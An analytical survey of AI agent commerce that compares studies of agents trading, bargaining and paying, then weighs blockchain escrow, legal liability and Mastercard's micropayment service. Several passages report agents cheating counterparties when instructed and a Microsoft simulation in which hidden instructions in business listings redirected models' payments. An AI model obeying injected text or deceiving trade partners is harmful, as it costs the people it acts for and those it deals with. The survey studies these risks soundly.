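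When agents had deadlines, they tried to promise an item twice 107 times, up from 71 without deadlines. They also agreed to many more deals, so the rate rose only from 4.9 to 5.6 attempts per 100 deals. Pressure to sell seems to have increased these attempts mostly by increasing the number of deals.

Agents also confirmed deals too early. In the three original markets, they confirmed 458 deals before the scheduled delivery or without an inspection. An escrow that pays out when the client confirms receipt would have released the money just as early. However, agents did not respond to any of the 282 false claims about reputation that reached them from sellers and buyers.

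Instructions to cheat raised average earnings from $20 to $33 per agent for the week, but inspections in the simulation couldn't expose a lie. When a buyer inspected an item at a meeting, the platform returned the quality stored with the listing. Wang and colleagues recalculated the results on the assumption that a real inspection would reveal the problem and the buyer would refuse. This removed 356 of the 370 bad deals, and instructions to cheat then raised average earnings only from $17.65 to $18.18. Cheating therefore gains little when buyers can inspect goods before paying, but a client that can't recognise invented prices in a menu file doesn't have that protection.

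### Agents that bargain for real people

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models traded real goods for a week in December 2025. They bought and sold the belongings of 69 of the company's employees, each of whom had a budget of $100. The agents negotiated in a chat channel without consulting anyone and agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then met to swap the goods.

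The agents had little chance to cheat because the people were colleagues and handed over the items in person. The experiment tests the agreement that comes before the payment dilemma. In parallel runs that didn't count, some employees' agents ran on the small model Haiku 4.5 instead of Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought it for $2.45 less, at an average price of about $20. Yet people rated the fairness of the deals almost identically, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 is fair to both sides. A principal with a weaker agent may therefore lose money at this stage without noticing, even if both sides keep their promises. Instructions to bargain hard made no significant difference to prices once the researchers allowed for higher asking prices.

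The weak point in *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft simulation (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), is choosing a provider. Agents for 100 customers look for a restaurant or a contractor among 300 businesses, ask questions and pay through a central system. The businesses don't take the money and disappear, but a customer gains only if its purchase includes everything it asked for.

When a search returned the three best matches, the leading models came close to the best possible result. With ordinary search, raising the limit from three results to 100 reduced customers' gains by 4 percent for GPT-4o, 44 percent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. According to Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* page, five models chose the first of three offers between 80 and 100 percent of the time. A cheat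 that answers quickly would have a large advantage with such customers.

The researchers also let a business lie about itself. Fake awards and reviews won it extra payments from two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. Hidden instructions in the business's description redirected every payment from those two and from GPT-4o, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack. In both Microsoft's study and Li and colleagues' x402 experiment, a listing's wording could decide who got paid, but the models differed more in Microsoft's study.

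### Why the studies disagree

The results conflict most clearly on contracts, which ranked first in *CoopEval* but did worse than plain messages in Ng and Shen's market. The contracts were different in the two studies. In *CoopEval*, players accept one contract for the whole game, and the program then makes the payments automatically. Most games offered no other reason to cooperate, so the contract could make a large difference. Ng and Shen's agents had to negotiate a new contract for each trade, and they already had a reason to cooperate because they would meet the same neighbours again. A contract seems most useful to strangers who deal once, provided that agreeing to it takes little effort and something enforces it.

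Reputation had only a weak effect in most of these studies, even though the ratings were far better evidence than most ratings on public ledgers. The models seem to use ratings badly. In the *Diagon* market, Liu and colleagues showed bidders each client's reputation before they bid, and clients still underpaid for some adequate work.

Instructions often affected cheating more than the remedy did. One line about fairness or total payoff nearly ended fraud by GPT-5.1, while instructions to cheat quadrupled bad deals by GPT-5.4. This helps a client little, because the provider's principal writes the instructions and the client can't see them. Paying first for the cleaning job requires two-thirds honesty, which GPT-5.4's record in *BazaarBench* would ordinarily meet, but not when it was instructed to cheat.

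Ng and Shen cite a 2025 experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues in which ordinary models contributed 69 to 94 percent of the time in a public goods game, while models that reason first contributed only 27 to 63 percent of the time. In *CoopEval*, a later study, recent models defected with or without reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues suspect this is because developers now train all models on text that reasoning models produced.

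None of these studies covers the strongest models in use at the end of 2026. All the evidence on deposits comes from GPT-4o, which is more than two years old, and DeepSeek-V3 has been replaced by V4, the version in *BazaarBench*. Newer models may be better at delegating to a mediator and resisting hidden instructions, but also at working out when cheating would benefit them. Even neighbouring versions can behave very differently. Given the same instructions to cheat, GPT-5.4 completed bad deals more than three times as often as GPT-5.5, and a client that hires a provider through A2A can't see which of the two it is dealing with.

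## The argument for doing without a central intermediary

Several of the remedies that worked best in these experiments had a flawless third party behind them, such as Ng and Shen's mediator. *The Agent Economy* argues that blockchains can fill that role. Its case has four steps:

1. Nobody can sue an agent, so courts can't protect those who deal with one.
2. Banks and card networks demand documents that agents don't have, and they are too slow and expensive for payments between programs.
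3. A smart contract enforces an agreement without either side having to trust the other.
4. Agents should therefore settle on blockchains, where they don't need people to open accounts, sign contracts or process payments.

The paper's larger aim is for agents to own assets and deal with humans as economic equals. Someone can accept the practical argument without sharing that aim. Gong, for example, values x402 because it lets an agent buy a small service without opening an account, but still wants strict limits on what the agent may do.

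### Who answers for an agent

The Chicago firm would sue the Lisbon company, not its software, which no court can fine or imprison. In the US, under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, two programs can form a contract for their users even if no person reviewed the terms. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract isn't invalid just because a program made it, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. The Chicago firm would therefore have to show that the Lisbon company controlled the key. Both laws are older than language models, and they don't clearly settle whether a company is bound when hidden instructions trick its agent into accepting bad terms.

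*The Agent Economy* partly concedes the point. It recommends holding an agent's creator or operator liable at first, then gradually moving to insurance and deposits. Deposits are a poor substitute when the harm can exceed the price. If the Lisbon provider leaks the firm's research and causes $5,000 of damage, a smart contract can take only the $20 the provider has locked. A court can reach the company's other assets, but an agent with no principal would have none.

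Fisher and McCormack (2026), in *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce*, propose a system that would make legal claims easier. Fisher runs a ledger company and McCormack runs the American Arbitration Association, so both organisations could gain business from it. They want four layers of evidence:

- **Human identity:** an identifiable person stands behind every agent.
- **Entity attestation:** records connect that person to the organisation they act for.
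- **Agreement integrity:** a permanent record that neither party controls shows the parties, the terms and the governing law.
- **Agent authorisation:** the agent can prove what it may do and for whom, and its principal can withdraw that permission.

Their main argument is that an agreement can include duties that continue after the payment is complete, such as correcting faulty work. Two agents may also keep different versions of what they agreed, and it can be hard to show later that any person intended the agreement. With all four layers, the injured party has someone to pursue, a record to produce and a court or arbitrator to decide the dispute. An arbitrator can also apply standards such as good faith, which fixed code can't interpret. Nick Szabo, who coined the term "smart contract" in 1994, included arbitrators in his design.

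Fisher and McCormack claim that a cheat would have to defeat all four layers at once. That seems too optimistic. A thief who steals an authorised agent's key can use the real identities behind it, and a real company can do bad work without forging anything. They cite more than $2.9 billion in yearly US losses from business email compromise, in which criminals typically pose as someone entitled to order a payment. The layers would probably do more to help victims find someone to sue than to stop cheating directly.

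Arbitration suits a dispute between parties in Chicago and Lisbon because the United States and Portugal both belong to the New York Convention, under which courts enforce foreign arbitration awards with few exceptions. But arbitration can cost too much for small losses. If a claim costs $500 that the client can't recover, and the client expects to win four times in five, the claim is worth bringing only if the loss is more than $625. A provider that cheats 1,000 clients of $10 each has taken $10,000, but none of them has a reason to bring a claim alone. They could share the cost if they found each other and could show that the same company was responsible.

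Fisher and McCormack accept that a two-dollar request needs less protection than a five-million-euro contract, but they don't say what it would cost to resolve a small dispute. Legal responsibility therefore matters most for large jobs, and for companies that cheat often enough to face a joint claim or prosecution.

### Mastercard's alternative for small payments

*The Agent Economy* is right that a 30-cent card fee rules out payments of a fraction of a cent, but separate blockchain payments don't work at that size either. One of the paper's examples is a tenth of a cent for a model's answer, which is less than the average fee on the Base blockchain, a quarter of a cent. Another is a ten-millionth of a dollar for storage. USDC, the main stablecoin used with x402, can't represent that amount because its smallest unit is a millionth of a dollar. The paper therefore relies on payment channels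 and other ways of combining many payments into one settlement.

A conventional company can combine payments too. In June 2026, Mastercard announced Agent Pay for Machines, a service for payments as small as fractions of a cent (Mastercard, 2026). According to Mastercard, a business approves a spending limit and chooses a card, a stablecoin wallet or a credit line to fund it. A smart contract records this authorisation. The agent then pays with signed vouchers to providers, who can check them without waiting for a blockchain transaction. Providers submit the collected vouchers together and receive ordinary money or stablecoins, and Mastercard guarantees the settlement.

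Mastercard's service uses blockchains but keeps the central company. *Mastercard launches protocol to let AI agents pay each other, send micropayments* (Weiss, 2026) reports that the service records agents' permissions on blockchains including Polygon, Solana and Base, so that several parties can check whether an agent is following its instructions. *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) describes an October demonstration in which the maker of a snack bar gave an agent $400 for an advertising campaign, to cover images, music and a script as well as the advertisements. The tool is built on x402, which can carry card payments as well as stablecoins, so using x402 doesn't necessarily mean avoiding the card companies.

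Mastercard's product page and launch announcement don't list a fee, but a rough calculation shows how much combining payments can save. If a provider collected 1,000 one-cent vouchers and paid Stripe's standard card rate once on the $10 total, the fee would be 59 cents. A thousand separate payments on Base would cost about $2.60. A payment channel on Base would need only a few transactions and could cost a cent or two, but the client would have to lock up a deposit for each provider. Mastercard's guarantee removes the need for those deposits if both sides trust Mastercard.

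The service should also be fast, because providers can accept a voucher immediately. Mastercard promises "machine speed" but gives no times. *The Agent Economy* acknowledges that blockchains generally take seconds to minutes to confirm a transaction, while agents can decide in milliseconds.

Refunds are less certain, because neither the product page nor the announcement sets out refund terms. The announcement mentions chargebacks, which reverse a card payment after a dispute, only in a statement from a partner that collects evidence for them. The company Eco says that consumers keep their chargeback rights under Agent Pay, Mastercard's older service for card purchases by agents, but businesses using the new service may not have the same rights. The blockchain record of an agent's permissions could show whether it was allowed to make a purchase, but someone would still have to decide whether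 the work was good.

The settlement guarantee alone doesn't solve the payment dilemma, because it only ensures that a signed voucher gets paid. Mastercard issues credentials to agents, which may be the stronger protection. If it withdrew them from cheats and recognised their owners when they reapplied, a provider that cheated would risk losing its business with everyone on the network.

It isn't clear how many agents use the service, and Vaughn notes in *Mastercard Built the Rails for Agent-to-Agent Payments. Now It Needs the Traffic* that no public audit of the agents' transaction volume exists. Mastercard's product chief, Jorn Lambert, told Weiss in June not to expect much revenue from it in the next year. By October, he told Roberts that shopping by agents had reached "a bit of a turning point", mainly because personal agents had become popular with consumers. That is weak evidence of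 demand for deals between strangers' agents. Still, the service shows that a conventional network can handle very small payments if it settles them together.

### What a smart contract can enforce

*The Agent Economy* gives the example of a contract that pays for a computation once it has checked a cryptographic proof. This works, but the paper goes on to describe the contract as an agreement, escrow agent and court system. A contract can enforce only conditions it can check, so it can't settle a dispute over a market report. Gong adds that a contract can't detect whether a malicious web page manipulated the agent that made the deal, so it will carry out a deal the client was tricked into as reliably as any other.

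The paper accepts part of this. It says that current methods of reporting outside events to a blockchain rely on data feeds run by people or on trusted third parties, and it calls for new methods. When no program can check the work, the two sides can avoid having to trust each other only if they both trust whoever reports the result.

Its safety proposals would add more such parties. Auditors would certify agents before they could enter some markets, several people or trusted agents would have to approve large payments, and designated bodies could halt a dangerous agent's transactions. These precautions are reasonable, but a body that can halt an agent's payments has much the same power over it as a bank does.

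### The intermediaries that remain

Most of the designs covered so far depend on at least one of the following, even though no single company runs the whole exchange:

| Intermediary | What it could do to the client | What it could do to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Stablecoin issuer | Freeze its money before a purchase or after a refund | Freeze its earnings after it has done the work |
| Facilitator | Refuse its payment, or report a failure after the money has moved | Report a payment that never happened |
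| Evaluator | Approve an empty file | Reject good work or fail to respond |
| Trusted starting agents in AgentValve, and whoever chooses them | Steer its first payments to accomplices | Leave too little room for newcomers |
| Holder of a contract's upgrade key | Change the rules and take its locked payment | Take the payment or deposit, or block its release |

Stablecoin issuers are probably the hardest intermediaries to avoid. An escrow contract usually keeps many users' money at one address. If the issuer froze that address because of one criminal, no client or provider could withdraw their money from the contract.

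Developers keep an upgrade key so that they can repair a contract. In a common arrangement, the money stays at a permanent address, which takes its rules from a second program. Whoever holds the key can replace that program, so a thief who got the key could install one that sends them all the money. Developers can require several people to approve a change, or delay it so that users can leave first. The delay doesn't help much under ERC-8183, because a client that has locked its payment can't withdraw it alone before the job's deadline. A contract without an upgrade key avoids this risk, but nobody can fix its mistakes.

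Dividing these powers limits what any one party can do but increases the number of parties that can spoil a deal. If each of five parties had a one-in-a-thousand chance of spoiling a job, about one job in 200 would fail. On the $10 job, the expected loss would be about 5 cents, which is tolerable. A client that used the same escrow contract for thousands of jobs at once could lose far more, because one misused upgrade key would affect them all.

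### What defenders can reply

The best argument for these designs is that users can replace many of the intermediaries. A client can switch to another facilitator for its next payment because the facilitator never held its money, whereas a seller expelled from a central marketplace may lose its customers, its ratings and access to its balance all at once. Switching facilitators is easy in principle, but most x402 payments on Base have gone through just one. Even some of Mastercard's partners favour open systems. The head of the payment company Rain says in Mastercard's announcement that payments "cannot run through a single closed ecosystem", though Rain sells payment services itself and so has an interest in keeping the market open.

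Public reputation records also have no owner. A provider with good ratings under ERC-8004 can show them on any website, so no marketplace can withhold them. This benefit is limited because the ratings are currently unreliable, and the websites that filter out fake ones have much of the power that a marketplace would have.

Open entry matters most for people whom banks and card companies turn away, although *The Agent Economy* presents exclusion as a problem for their agents, which have no passports. A freelancer whose country has poor card services could sell a $10 cleaning job for stablecoins with only a key and an internet connection. To spend the money locally, the freelancer may have to sell the stablecoins through an exchange that asks for the same documents as a bank. It still helps that the freelancer can earn the money before needing those documents.

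Defenders can also answer Fisher and McCormack's argument that paying from a cryptocurrency wallet leaves no person, jurisdiction or recourse by separating payment from identity. The Lisbon company could sign the agreement in its legal name, accept a particular court or arbitrator, and still take payment in stablecoins. For large jobs this seems better than relying on the ledger or the law alone, because escrow protects the payment and a legal claim can cover other losses.

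### Money laundering and price-fixing

Open entry helps criminals as well as freelancers. Gong explains that in regulated finance, software can't act as a counterparty until an institution has checked identities, screened for money laundering and settled who is liable. Public blockchains let accounts controlled by software transact without any of these steps. A launderer could use one agent to hire another for a worthless job, and the payment would look like ordinary trade.

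If small payments were exempt from checks, a launderer could move $100,000 as 10,000 payments of $10 for about $26 in fees on Base. An exemption would therefore need a limit per person instead of per payment. To enforce that limit, someone would have to know which accounts belong to the same person.

The power to freeze stablecoins is partly a response to this problem. Under the GENIUS Act, a US law of July 2025, licensed issuers must be able to freeze tokens when a lawful order requires it, and they are subject to US anti-money-laundering rules. Agents that want a regulated digital dollar must therefore accept an issuer that can freeze their tokens. They could use bitcoin, which has no issuer, but its value is much less stable.

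A public ledger that shows prices immediately helps honest clients compare offers, but it may also make it easier for providers to fix prices, because a cartel can quickly catch members that undercut it. Suppose two providers share the cleaning market equally and both charge $14 for work that costs them $6. Either could charge slightly less and take every job until the other noticed and started a price war that wiped out both sides' profits. If the other notices after one round of deals, the cartel holds when δ, the weight each gives the next round, is at least 0.5. If it takes ten rounds, δ must be at least 0.93. With *n* providers and a delay of *k* rounds, the condition is δ*ᵏ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

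A smart contract could enforce a cartel's price agreement, which courts refuse to do. Each member would lock a deposit in the contract and lose it if the ledger showed that they had taken a job below the agreed price. Members could still cheat by secretly refunding clients.

Price-fixing is still not inevitable. In Erlei and Meub's 16-round markets, competition pushed prices down, and in an open market a newcomer can undercut a cartel. But the entry fees, deposits and unpaid first jobs that protect clients from disposable identities also make it harder for newcomers to compete. And when providers use anonymous keys, a client that asks three of them for a price may unknowingly get all three offers from the same company.
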